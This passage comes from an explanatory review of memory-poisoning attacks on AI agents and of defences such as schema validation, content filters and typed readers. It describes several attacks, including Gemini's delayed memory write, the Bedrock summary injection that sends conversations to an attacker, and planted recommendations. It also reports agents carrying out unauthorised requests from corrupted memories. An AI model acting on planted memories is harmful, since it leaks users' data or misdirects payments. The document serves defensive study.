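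This last figure depends heavily on the attacker's skill. Yang and colleagues had another model revise the attack for each memory system, using feedback from test runs. With Letta, the agent then retrieved the poisoned memory in 72% of later tasks, up only slightly from 65%, but the share of tasks that served the attacker tripled to 46%. The revised text mainly changed how the agent reacted to a memory it was already retrieving.

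The poison also spread to entries written after the original poisoning. With A-MEM, these later entries appeared in about 40% of the tasks that retrieved any poison, and in 63% with a revised version of the attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

They then filled the store in advance with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation, and retrieval and later harm fell for every system. The attacker's goal figured in none of the later tasks with Letta and in 5.3% with Memora, the highest rate. Because a small chance per task adds up over a long sequence, 45% of the sequences with Memora still included at least one task that served the attacker.

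*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports an even steeper drop with MINJA, the attack in which an ordinary user makes an agent confuse two patients' records. With GPT-4o-mini and an empty memory, the agent returned the wrong patient's data in 62% of attempts. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the victim, the rate fell to about 6%. With Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 53% to zero.

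The cause lies in how this agent searches. It retrieves the stored questions closest to the new one by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Legitimate questions that mention only the victim are closer than poisoned ones that also mention the second patient, so they take the available places. Raising the number of attack prompts from two to four made no significant difference. Raising the number of retrieved entries did, because it let the poisoned ones back in:

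| Entries retrieved | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

The experiment was small, with one pair of patients, one question and 50 versions of the attack. Sunil and colleagues expect a hospital system with millions of records to be much harder to poison. That doesn't follow directly from their results, because only records about the same patient would be retrieved instead of the poisoned ones, and a patient may have few. Existing memories may also give little protection against the supplier email. The store may well contain the supplier's old account number, but according to the email that number is out of date, so an assistant that retrieves both has a reason to use the new one.

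### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The headline figures measure different things, so comparing them does not show that one agent or attack is worse than another.

| Study | Figure | What counts as success | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | 64.70% (Hermes) | A later response reflects the poison | Successful writes |
| MemSecBench | 50.3% | A verified harmful action | All cases |
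| Hidden in Memory | 60% to 89% | The memory shapes an agent's actions in a related task | Memories already in the context |
| Gao and colleagues | 62.55% | The response matches the attacker's target | All cases |
| Yang and colleagues | 21.02% (A-MEM) | The agent carries out the attacker's goal | All later tasks |
| Sunil and colleagues | 62% (empty memory) | The agent returns the wrong patient's data | All attempts |

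MPBench and MemoryDojo both report a "retrieval success rate", but they define it differently. MPBench requires a change in the agent's behaviour, while MemoryDojo requires only that the poison appear among the retrieved entries.

The strength of the attack can matter more than any property of the agent. In *Hidden in Memory*, GPT-5.5 stored 4.2% of planted memories about its conversational behaviour when the attacker disguised them as a user review, and 99.8% with the optimised template. GPT-5.5 was also much harder to poison when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tools of a Claude or Gemini assistant. The choice of model can matter just as much. In Motwani's study, attack success rates against undefended models ranged from 2% to 93%. Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies because the attack and the scoring stay the same, but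 the results may not hold for another model or memory system.

### Demonstrations on commercial products

Researchers have also poisoned the memory of products that people use. Security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Google's Gemini in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. The attack dates from February 2025, according to the OECD's AI incident monitor (*Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory*, 2025).

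Gemini generally avoided sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while processing untrusted material. Rehberger got around this by delaying the write until the user's next reply. The user asks Gemini to summarise a document, and hidden instructions in the document make Gemini add a condition to its summary that it should save certain facts if the user gives a common reply. When the user gives that reply, Gemini saves the facts as if the user had asked it to. This is conditional command insertion in Dash and colleagues' scheme. In the demonstration, Gemini stored a false age of 102 for Rehberger and repeated it when asked.

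Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could catch the change. Google rated the problem as low in both likelihood and impact, but Rehberger replied that the impact on an individual user could still be significant. The demonstration shows that a document could affect a later answer through a saved memory, but not how often this would succeed.

*When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack through session summaries. The team built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation, and Bedrock adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep the summaries for up to 365 days.

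The victim asks the assistant to read a web page prepared by the attacker. Hidden text on the page imitates the markup that separates the recorded conversation from the summarising model's instructions, so the model treats the attacker's text as part of its instructions and includes it in the summary. The victim sees an ordinary answer because the hidden text targets the later summary. In the next session, the assistant silently sends the victim's conversation to the attacker's server while helping with travel plans.

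Unit 42 stressed that this wasn't a flaw in the Bedrock platform and that it had left Bedrock's Guardrails, an optional set of filters, switched off. Amazon's representatives said that Guardrails with its prompt-attack policy would provide effective protection, but the demonstration didn't test that configuration.

*Hidden in Memory* reports a manual test of its attack on the public websites of three assistants. The planted memory was stored in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These numbers would overstate the risk from a random attack, because the researchers chose examples that had already worked in their experiments. They also measure only whether the memory was stored.

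### Companies that plant recommendations

The best evidence of memory poisoning outside research comes from Microsoft's February 2026 post on the poisoning of AI recommendations. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant promotional content in an assistant's memory. The 31 companies behind them were real businesses, including a security vendor, and worked in more than a dozen industries such as health, finance and law.

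Most of the prompts were embedded in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made code and plugins, which website owners can use without technical skill. Their sellers advertise them as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

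This route breaks an assumption in Dash and colleagues' model, that the attacker can't enter text as the user. The company's text arrives in the field where the user normally types, so a runtime that records only the channel would attribute it to the user, its most trusted source.

Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many memories changed or how many later recommendations were biased. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. The count may also miss subtler attempts. Every prompt Microsoft found contained an explicit command to remember something, and the searches it recommends to security teams look for such words, so they would miss a link that put a plain false statement in the request.

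## What can schema validation catch?

A schema describes the form a record must have, and ordinary code checks each record against it before storage. The check does not use a language model, so the same record always gets the same result, however persuasive its wording.

A schema for memories can contain several kinds of rule:

- A required field must be present. A bank account record, for instance, has to name a supplier.
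- A type fixes the kind of value a field holds, such as a number, a date or text.
- A length limit caps the size of a value.
- A list of permitted values restricts a field to a few choices, such as "active" and "closed".
- A reference must match a record that already exists, such as a supplier in the firm's accounts.
- A rule across fields compares values with each other. An account's closing date, for example, can't come before its opening date.

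*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) describes a schema as a contract for what an agent must remember. In its example, a software team rejects the Postgres database for a component and uses Redis instead. The schema requires a component, a database and a status, so the agent has to save Redis as active and Postgres as rejected, rather than one vague sentence about both. A prompt could include the same requirements but couldn't enforce them. The paper uses schemas to stop an agent from losing important facts, but they are also useful against an attacker because they limit what can enter memory.

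### One field for one subject

A schema can do little if the agent saves memories through a general tool that accepts any text, because almost any sentence passes. *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning*, a guide from the memory software vendor Zep, recommends narrow operations instead. For example, an operation for preferences takes a subject, a field, a value and the event the value came from. A hostile email can still get the model to record a false preference, but it is much less able to add a general rule about how the agent should work.

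It's unclear how much this helps in practice. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), models with a general tool for saving facts stored planted content in 40% to 100% of runs. When researchers removed the tool from six models, they found no planted memories in 40 runs with each. But the experiment counted a planted memory only when the model called that tool, so removing it guaranteed a count of zero. The paper doesn't report a test of a narrower tool.

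The bookkeeping assistant could have an operation that records a supplier's bank account. An invented schema for it might look like this:

| Field | Filled in by | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `supplier_id` | Model | Required; matches a supplier in the firm's accounts |
| `account_number` | Model | Required; exactly eight digits |
| `valid_from` | Model | Required; a date no more than 90 days after `received_at` |
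| `note` | Model | Optional; text of at most 200 characters |
| `source` | Runtime | Required; owner, outside email, web page or tool result |
| `received_at` | Runtime | Required; date and time |
| `trust_label` | Runtime | Required; confirmed or unconfirmed, and confirmed only if `source` is owner |

The runtime rejects any request in which the model has filled in one of the last three fields. The model has read the supplier's email, and a forged email could mislead it by appearing to pass on a message from the owner. The runtime can instead identify the source from how the text arrived, regardless of its contents.

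The schema also records the date a fact takes effect separately from the date the runtime received it. Many memory systems settle conflicts in favour of the newest fact, so an attacker can give a false claim a late date to displace a verified one, as Zep points out. The email supplies the date the new account takes effect, but it can't alter the date of receipt.

### Three test records

Suppose the assistant reads three outside emails in March and proposes a record from each. As before, a harmless instruction about blue paper stands in for a hostile one.

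| Field | Misplaced instruction | Forged number | Instruction in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| `supplier_id` | S-014 | S-014 | S-014 |
| `account_number` | Print invoices on blue paper | 20481937 | 55307162 (genuine) |
| `valid_from` | 1 April | 1 April | 1 April |
| `note` | | New bank from April | Print invoices on blue paper |
| `source` | Outside email | Outside email | Outside email |
| `trust_label` | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
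| Result | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |

The misplaced instruction fails because it isn't eight digits long. The code doesn't have to recognise it as an instruction, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker. But the format also rejects the account numbers of suppliers abroad, which can contain letters and be up to 34 characters long. If the firm allowed any text of that length, the instruction would pass. It would be better to accept the international format as a second option and verify the check digits, which ordinary text would almost never satisfy.

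Check digits would not stop the forged number, since the fraudster's account is real. To keep it out, the firm could accept new numbers only from the owner, but the assistant would then reject genuine changes that arrive by email, and the owner would have to type each one in. Zep suggests using a gate at the time of payment. The gate looks up the approved account in the firm's own supplier list instead of using the number in memory. The assistant can still remember that the supplier has announced a change and remind the owner to check it. However, someone has to keep the list up to date, and if they copy the forged number from the email without checking it, the payment would still go to the fraudster.

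The instruction in the note passes validation because the schema allows any short text in that field. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of how prompt injections grow into larger attacks, says more generally that a fixed structure reduces confusion between data and commands but doesn't stop attackers from abusing the meaning of what they put in a permitted field. The firm could replace the note with a fixed list of reasons, such as "new bank" or "company merged", but the assistant could then no longer record other details, such as that the supplier's accounts office closes on Fridays.

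### What the writing model may not decide

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, extend this division of labour to an agent's whole long-term memory. They study worms, texts that get one agent to store them and pass them on to others. In their design, summaries, tool output and the model's own notes can go only into a store of candidates, which the agent never loads automatically. Code promotes a candidate $c$ to trusted memory under one condition:

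$$\text{Promote}(c) = 1 \iff \text{Schema}(c) \land \text{SourceAllowed}(c) \land \text{ScopeAllowed}(c) \land \text{Auth}(c) \le A_{\max} \land \text{TTL}(c) \le T_{\max}.$$

The schema excludes standing instructions, commands and tool permissions. The entry must also come from an allowed source and apply to an allowed area, and its authority and lifetime (TTL) must stay below limits set by the runtime. Even when an entry passes these checks, the runtime puts only a fixed, safe part of the trusted memory into the context. For the supplier record, it could leave the note out of the context, so that the owner could read it but the model couldn't.

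In tests on one agent framework, the promotion check rejected the worms' text. But the check combined the schema with a search for typical injection patterns, and Zha and Wang didn't test the two separately. They report that ordinary work continued but don't say how many useful memories the check rejected. Worms are also relatively easy for a schema to catch because they must contain instructions to spread, whereas a forged account number contains none.

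*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in the memory of a defence system, which screens requests to a language model for attempts to get around its safety training. Each memory entry pairs the conditions for blocking a harmful request with similar but harmless requests that the system should allow. After an interaction, one model call determines whether to create, update or delete an entry or leave the store unchanged, and another writes the content. Code then rejects any entry that breaks the schema, nearly duplicates an existing one or would take the store past its limit of 200 entries.

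When Membrane searches its memory, it multiplies each entry's similarity score by an authority weight, which the model that writes entries can't set. A misleading interaction may still produce a bad entry, but the model can't raise that entry's ranking by marking it as important.

Choi and colleagues also poisoned this memory, in part to make Membrane refuse harmless requests. At a poison rate of 20%, an attacker who had to go through the normal writing process raised the refusal rate for such requests from 10.8% to 15.4%. An attacker who wrote directly into the store, where the validator doesn't apply, raised it to 32.1%. The validator may not explain the difference, because the second attacker also knew the schema and designed entries to fit it, and the poisoning tests include no run with the validator switched off. The clearest benefit came from cutting the weight of unvetted entries to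 a tenth, after which the directly written ones no longer came up in searches.

### A common format and where to enforce it

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard format that would let any agent work with any memory system. The format uses JSON Schema, a widely used language for describing the structure of data, to define five operations: remember, recall, forget, merge and expire. A remember request must contain the agent's identifier, one of four memory types and the content.

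The content of a memorywire entry is free text. The source and a confidence value between 0 and 1 are both optional, and confidence defaults to 1. A forged account number with no source and full confidence therefore fits the format. Munirathinam acknowledges that memorywire can't prevent a trusted agent from planting a malicious entry after a prompt injection, though the source field helps with cleaning up afterwards. A developer can also require human approval, which hides an entry from searches until a reviewer accepts it.

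The format is stricter about dangerous operations. A request to forget must name particular entries or give a filter, so an agent can't wipe the store by leaving both out. Stored procedures consist of states and the transitions between them, and the code accepts only a short list of keys for each transition. It rejects three keys that could make the runtime load and run arbitrary code. A schema works very well here because the danger comes from the record's structure. The drawback is that a stored procedure can't use those keys to call custom code.

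Such rules protect a store only if every route into it enforces them. When Munirathinam tested memorywire with five memory systems, three accepted an expiry policy that had no conditions and treated it as matching everything. A developer relying on the common format would have misjudged how those systems handled deletion.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives similar advice in *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs*. It warns developers not to check only what users type, because tool output, messages from other agents and memory consolidation also add to memory. Each type of input should have its own JSON schema, with required fields, types, length limits and permitted values. A content filter should then examine the input's meaning, and a further check should test whether it fits the current task. AWS recommends blocking clearly harmful inputs and holding ambiguous ones for a person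 to review. Its own memory service extracts long-term memories in the background after an event arrives, so AWS tells developers to validate the event before submitting it.

MITRE ATLAS lists input and output validation for agents as mitigation AML.M0033. The text, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, recommends a common data format, schema validation, checks for leaks of sensitive information and the removal of injections and unsafe code. It also recommends validating outside the agent. This matters because an attacker's text can influence a model that checks its own memories but can't override a length limit enforced by separate code.

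### Readers that return only typed values

A developer can also apply a schema earlier, to the information that leaves an untrusted document. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that divide the work between models. One model, which has no tools, reads the document and may return only a restricted value, such as yes or no, a number or a choice from a fixed list. Another model can act but never sees the document.

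In one example, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate reader examines each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can no longer make the agent send other files to the attacker, but it can still be misclassified as an invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the attacker could get the same result by supplying a real invoice. In a similar design for job applications, a hostile résumé can make the reader report too many years of experience.

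*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested typed readers on three agents. The readers could return whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, and choices from a fixed list. For the shopping agent, the reader turned each product review into two scores from 0 to 10. For the calendar agent, it returned suggested meeting times from a set of slots. For the bug-fixing agent, it returned the kind of bug and the relevant files and line numbers.

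| Agent | Attacker's goal achieved: no defence | Attacker's goal achieved: typed reader | Tasks completed without attack: no defence | Tasks completed without attack: typed reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The attacks disappeared because a number or a choice from a fixed list can't carry an instruction. The shopping and scheduling agents performed as well as before, since scores and time slots contain what they need. The bug-fixing agent performed worse because a bug report explains the problem in text that the acting model no longer sees.

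These results are strong evidence that the method works against injected commands, but Jacob and colleagues state that it doesn't prevent misinformation. An eight-digit account number is a whole number, so the one in the forged supplier email would pass through such a reader unchanged. The experiments covered only single tasks and didn't involve long-term memory.

### Why false precedents pass

A false precedent, such as an invented record of a successful print job, can have the same fields as a genuine one: a task, some steps and a good outcome. A schema describes only this structure, so both records pass validation.

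The firm could use a reference rule that requires every experience to point to a job in the runtime's own log. That should exclude the invented successes in MemoryGraft, as long as the agent's code can't write to the log. It wouldn't exclude the entries in MINJA, which come from real exchanges. The rule would also stop the assistant from saving lessons from a colleague's notes or a published guide.

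*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of programming agents, requires each memory to cite original material, such as a command's output, a code change or human feedback. The system can withhold a memory that lacks sufficient support until someone reviews it. But observations of files also count as original material, so a false precedent from a hostile file could pass by citing that file.

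Stricter rules would still check one record at a time. Gao and colleagues argue that such checks, made when the agent writes each record, miss harm that arises only when the agent later retrieves several records together or meets a particular situation. They tested both kinds of poison, combined and dormant, in their MemPoison benchmark.

### Whether schemas reduce poisoning

No published experiment seems to run the same poisoning attacks against the same memory with and without schema validation. *DreamBench-SWE* compared typed memories with untyped summaries but found no harmful memories in either, so the comparison can't show whether typing affects safety.

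The closest evidence comes from *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026), which studies ordinary errors with no attacker involved. One model reads a company's history and keeps a memory of who may do what. A second model receives only this memory and decides whether to carry out a request. In one case, a buyer may order lunches and coffee from a caterer until an amendment limits this to lunches. A later purchasing record, which has no power to change permissions, lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model adds this category to the memory, and the second approves the buyer's order for refreshments.

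The researchers compared free text with typed records that had to pass schema validation. They tested seven models as writers and two as executors, on tasks in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. Some writers saw the whole history at once, while others updated the memory as each part arrived.

| Memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, whole history at once | 1.3% | 97.4% |
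| Typed, whole history at once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Free text, updated in steps | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Typed, updated in steps | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Typed with a notes field, updated in steps | 14.7% | 93.3% |

Long-running agents usually update their memory in steps. With this kind of updating, the typed records did worse than free text in all three fields of work. The records had the right form, but some contained permissions that nobody had granted. When the memory contained such a permission, the executor acted on it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers replaced the memory with a correct one, the executor did so in 1 of 390 trials.

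Validation also caused some of the errors. If an update failed the check and one attempt at repair, the system kept the old memory, so a permission stayed in force when the rejected update was meant to withdraw it. This was the main kind of failure in cybersecurity. Adding an instruction to record only permissions from authorised people made the writers produce more malformed updates there, and the share of unauthorised requests that went through rose from 10.5% to 20.4%. Developers therefore have to decide what happens after a rejection as well as what to reject, because keeping the old entry is dangerous if the rejected update was a genuine correction rather than a forgery.

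An attacker can hide instructions in a free-text notes field, which is a reason to remove it. But when there was no attacker, adding a notes field roughly halved unauthorised actions on average. The benefit depended on which model did the writing, and in cybersecurity the field increased unauthorised actions.

Cerruti and colleagues also tested a rule similar to the one that would have blocked the forged account number. The rule kept a permission only if every source cited in its record had the power to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but the share of legitimate requests carried out fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the rule deleted valid permissions whose records also cited a colleague. Some false permissions remained in records that cited the right person but got the scope or dates wrong.

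## What can content filtering catch?

The forged account number passes schema validation because its form is correct. A content filter examines the meaning of the text, but most existing filters come from work on prompt injection, so they look mainly for commands.

### How filters decide

The simplest filters use phrase rules. Ordinary code searches a text for wording common in injections and blocks the text if it finds any. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested a set of eight such patterns. The rules run almost instantly, but they find only wording that somebody has listed.

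A classifier is usually a small language model trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. *PISmith* (2026), a study of attacks on such defences, describes PIGuard as a classifier of this kind with an added measure against false alarms. A classifier can recognise a familiar attack in new wording, but it may miss kinds of attack missing from its training examples.

Some filters remove the suspicious part of a text and let the agent read the rest. DataFilter removes content it classifies as potentially malicious. *CommandSans* (2025) describes a filter that works on single tokens. According to *PARSE* (2026), this filter targets instructions meant for an AI system and leaves those meant for people. It should therefore keep an invoice's request to pay within 30 days but remove a command telling the assistant to save something. If such a filter makes a mistake, the user may lose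 a few words instead of a whole document.

A language model can also check text for injections. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that asks a general-purpose model whether a text contains an injection. If the model answers yes, it copies out the injected passage, and ordinary code deletes the matching words from the original. The model can also take the user's task into account, since an injected instruction usually asks for something the user didn't want.

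Anomaly scores measure how unusual a text is. A common one is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words hard to predict:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave each of the $N$ tokens, based on the tokens before it. *MemMorph* (2026) describes a filter that rejects a record if its perplexity exceeds that of 95% of harmless records, so it also rejects about one harmless record in 20. Perplexity can expose a string of odd tokens, but a fluent false statement may score the same as a true one. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for anomalies in the metadata of a batch of retrieved entries, because a coordinated attack can leave patterns there that don't appear in the text.

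Finally, a filter can compare several memories. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, have the model work out how it would handle the current request using each retrieved memory separately. The system reduces each answer to a chain of reasoning steps, $\hat\rho_i$, and scores how far that chain departs from the set of all chains, $\hat P$:

$$s_i = \mathcal{S}_{\text{div}}(\hat\rho_i, \hat P).$$

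The filter drops memory $i$ if its score $s_i$ exceeds a threshold. It also saves the rejected chain as a "lesson", and the agent has to revise any later plan that resembles a saved lesson.

### Writing and reading

A filter at write time can check the whole email and its sender, but it checks the email only once, without access to what the owner will ask five weeks later. Wei and colleagues give the example of a stored instruction to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which seems reasonable until the agent receives a phishing email.

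At read time, a filter can use the current request and the other retrieved memories as context, as A-MemGuard does. But the entry it checks is often short, such as a supplier's name and eight digits. If the agent has rewritten a command from an email as a plain statement, the entry no longer contains the wording that would have revealed the attack. A read-time filter also checks the same entry each time the agent retrieves it, so it can repeat a mistake.

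### Prompt-injection filters against memory poisoning

Dash and colleagues tested four filters on their MPBench attacks and on harmless texts. They then retrained PIGuard and CommandSans on memory poisoning and adapted PromptArmor to it. Strong-signal attacks contain a marker such as a command, while weak-signal attacks look like ordinary facts or records.

| Filter | All attacks detected | Strong-signal attacks detected | Weak-signal attacks detected | False positive rate |
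|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

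PromptArmor did best, but it missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. DataFilter did worse than random guessing as a detector here, since it flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as attacks.

PromptArmor performs far better on ordinary prompt injection. Shi and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack scenarios. With GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini as the judge, it missed fewer than 1% of injections and flagged fewer than 1% of clean tool results. With the older GPT-3.5, it missed 15.74% and flagged 11.24%. Dash and colleagues used a judge with 70 billion parameters, so the choice of model may explain some of the difference between the benchmarks. It can't explain the gap between strong and weak signals within MPBench, where the judge was the same.

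Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining didn't meaningfully improve detection. This is true of PromptArmor, which got slightly worse, but seems too harsh on PIGuard and CommandSans. Retraining raised PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks from 18% to 47%, though with more false positives, and cut CommandSans's false positive rate from 45% to under 9%.

They also describe weak-signal attacks as indistinguishable from legitimate content, but PromptArmor flagged 42.50% of them and only 1% of the harmless texts, so many of the attacks must have contained some clue. One of their examples tells people to re-enter their login details at an unfamiliar web address, which looks like phishing even without a command. A new account number gives a filter much less evidence of an attack.

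Even a false positive rate of 1% matters when attacks are rare. If one text in a thousand were an attack, PromptArmor would flag about 15 harmless texts for every attack it caught. But judges have improved since *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), in which a detector based on the small model Gemma2-9B missed 65.8% of memory attacks and flagged 20.4% of harmless cases.

### Plain false statements

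*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested poison that contains no command. The experiment used LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answers to questions in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a model was given the question and the true answer, and wrote three short, ordinary exchanges that asserted a wrong answer. In one case, the user has 20 playlists on a music service, but the false exchanges give the number as 15. The 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the total and cut the agent's accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300.

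The attack was stronger than the small percentage makes it sound. For each question, the agent searched a separate history of roughly 250 exchanges, and the attacker wrote three false ones for that question, reusing its key words. A false exchange ranked first every time, and false exchanges made up a fifth of those retrieved. An attacker who had to guess the questions would probably do less damage, but the forger of the supplier email can safely assume that the owner will pay the supplier again.

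The memory system, Aegis, screens every entry before storing it, but the screen stopped none of the 360 false memories. Karunanidhi, whose company makes Aegis, also tested the screen on prompt injections to check that it wasn't simply weak. The table shows the results as each stage of the screen is added, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the final classifier. Direct injections are commands addressed to the model, and indirect ones appear in content that an agent reads while using a tool.

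| Stages in use | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | False positives on harmless text with suspicious words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adding a search for passwords and other secrets | 0% | 62.0% | 0% |
| Adding phrase rules | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| Adding a language model classifier | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

The full screen thus caught 83.2% of indirect injections (a recall of 0.832). The phrase rules caught none of them. Without the classifier, all the catches came from the search for secrets, which flagged text that resembled login details. Karunanidhi rightly doesn't count this as detecting injections, although it did stop the attacks.

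### Can a filter tell that a statement is false?

Karunanidhi argues that a better filter wouldn't have helped. The true and false playlist counts are worded similarly, so nothing in the text shows which is correct. A filter could catch the false count if it had the correct one to compare it with, but then the agent wouldn't need the memory.

The argument is convincing for a fact that only the user or the supplier knows, when the filter has only the sentence to go on. It is weaker for other falsehoods. A capable model can reject a claim that conflicts with general knowledge. It can also flag a rule to skip a security check as dangerous, whether or not the user asked for it. A filter can also detect a problem without having the right answer. In Karunanidhi's experiment, the true number of playlists was in the same store, so a filter that compared new entries with old ones could have detected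 the conflict.

Some designs include such contradiction checks. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) describes an earlier system, MIVL, that scores each proposed entry by combining contradictions between memories with other signs, such as command-like wording. The system in *MemGuard* (2026) keeps links between conflicting memories, along with the results of earlier checks, and uses them to decide what to retrieve, merge or archive. It outperformed the strongest competing memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Those gains were on ordinary tasks, so they don't show how well the links would protect an agent from an attacker.

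A contradiction shows that at least one entry is wrong or out of date, but not which one. Honest information often contradicts older information, and LongMemEval has a category of questions about facts that have changed. A genuine change of bank conflicts with the supplier's old account number just as much as a forged one does. The assistant could reasonably ask the owner about the conflict. It would not have this reason to ask about a false statement on a new subject, because no existing entry would contradict it.

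Outside evidence can show whether an entry is true if the firm has a source that the attacker can't change. Sunil and colleagues suggest using a protected database to check any claim that one patient's records have moved to another. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) applies the idea to claims that the agent has already done something, such as validating a source, by comparing them with a record of what ran. This reduced attack success to 0%, with no false positives in any of nine combinations of model and scenario. The method works well for these claims because the runtime carries out the agent's actions and can log them. It can't confirm a supplier's new account number, because the supplier opened the account outside the runtime.

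### Agreement among memories

A-MemGuard looks for the answer that most of the retrieved memories support. Wei and colleagues tested it on an agent that answers questions about medical records. They attacked the agent with AgentPoison, which plants records that a trigger phrase later brings up.

| Model and search method | Attack success without defence | With a language model judge | With A-MemGuard |
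|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% | 100% | 36.17% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% | 72.34% | 36.17% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% | 100% | 12.77% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% | 100% | 6.38% |

These are end-to-end rates, which measure the final outcome of the task. Wei and colleagues' headline claim of a reduction of over 95% matches only the retrieval stage of this experiment, where attack success fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The end-to-end reduction was between 64% and 94%. On another task, which requires reasoning about general knowledge, attack success in one configuration fell only from 48.14% to 42.85%. A-MemGuard did better against MINJA, the attack through ordinary user queries, reducing average success from about 66% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and 23% with Llama.

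In two configurations, 36% of attacks still succeeded even though almost no poisoned records got through retrieval. Some of these successes may have been ordinary mistakes, because even without an attack the defended agent got 29% of the medical questions wrong in one configuration and 36% in the other.

A-MemGuard relies on most of the retrieved memories being sound. While poisoned records were rare, comparing more memories reduced the attack success rate, from 42.13% with two memories to 4.25% with eight. But *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) shows that agreement between memories stops protecting the agent once most of them are forged. Karunanidhi's attack planted three matching falsehoods per question, and A-MemGuard normally compares four memories, so the false answer could easily be in the majority.

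At the other extreme, there may be only one relevant memory. When Pan and colleagues adapted A-MemGuard for their MemForm benchmark, they had to skip the comparison in that case because there was no other record to compare. A vote wouldn't solve the firm's problem either. If the store contains several old invoices with the old account number, a vote would favour that number over any change, including a genuine one.

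Comparison is also slow because the model has to reason about each memory separately. *MIND* (2026) tested a lighter filter and measured an average of 23 seconds per task, 70.4% faster than A-MemGuard and 20.6% faster than a language model judge.

### Filters that combine several signs

A filter can combine several signs into one score and store an entry only if the score is high enough. Sunil and colleagues built such a defence for the medical agent that MINJA targets. It gives each proposed memory a trust score between 0 and 1, based on whether the generated code is safe and relevant, whether the text contains known poisoning patterns and whether the agent's answer was correct. This score is based on content, unlike a trust label, which depends on where an item came from. The researchers could check the agent's answers against the correct ones in a dataset, which a working hospital usually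 couldn't do.

One experiment ran 101 poisoning queries against two models, each of which served as both the agent and its guard. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence evaluated 23 entries, scored them from 0 to 0.4 and rejected them all, so the agent stored no poison but also nothing useful. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it evaluated 151 entries and stored 82, of which 54 were poison.

Sunil and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold carefully, but their results suggest that that wouldn't have been enough. Every entry that Gemini stored had a score of 1.0, and every rejected entry scored 0.4 or less, so any threshold between those values would have let in the same 54 poisoned entries. The defence also lowers the scores of old memories over time, but this would affect true and false entries of the same age equally. Sunil and colleagues write that the defence acted as a "confidence filter" instead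 of a security filter, because the model assigned high confidence to well-phrased attacks.

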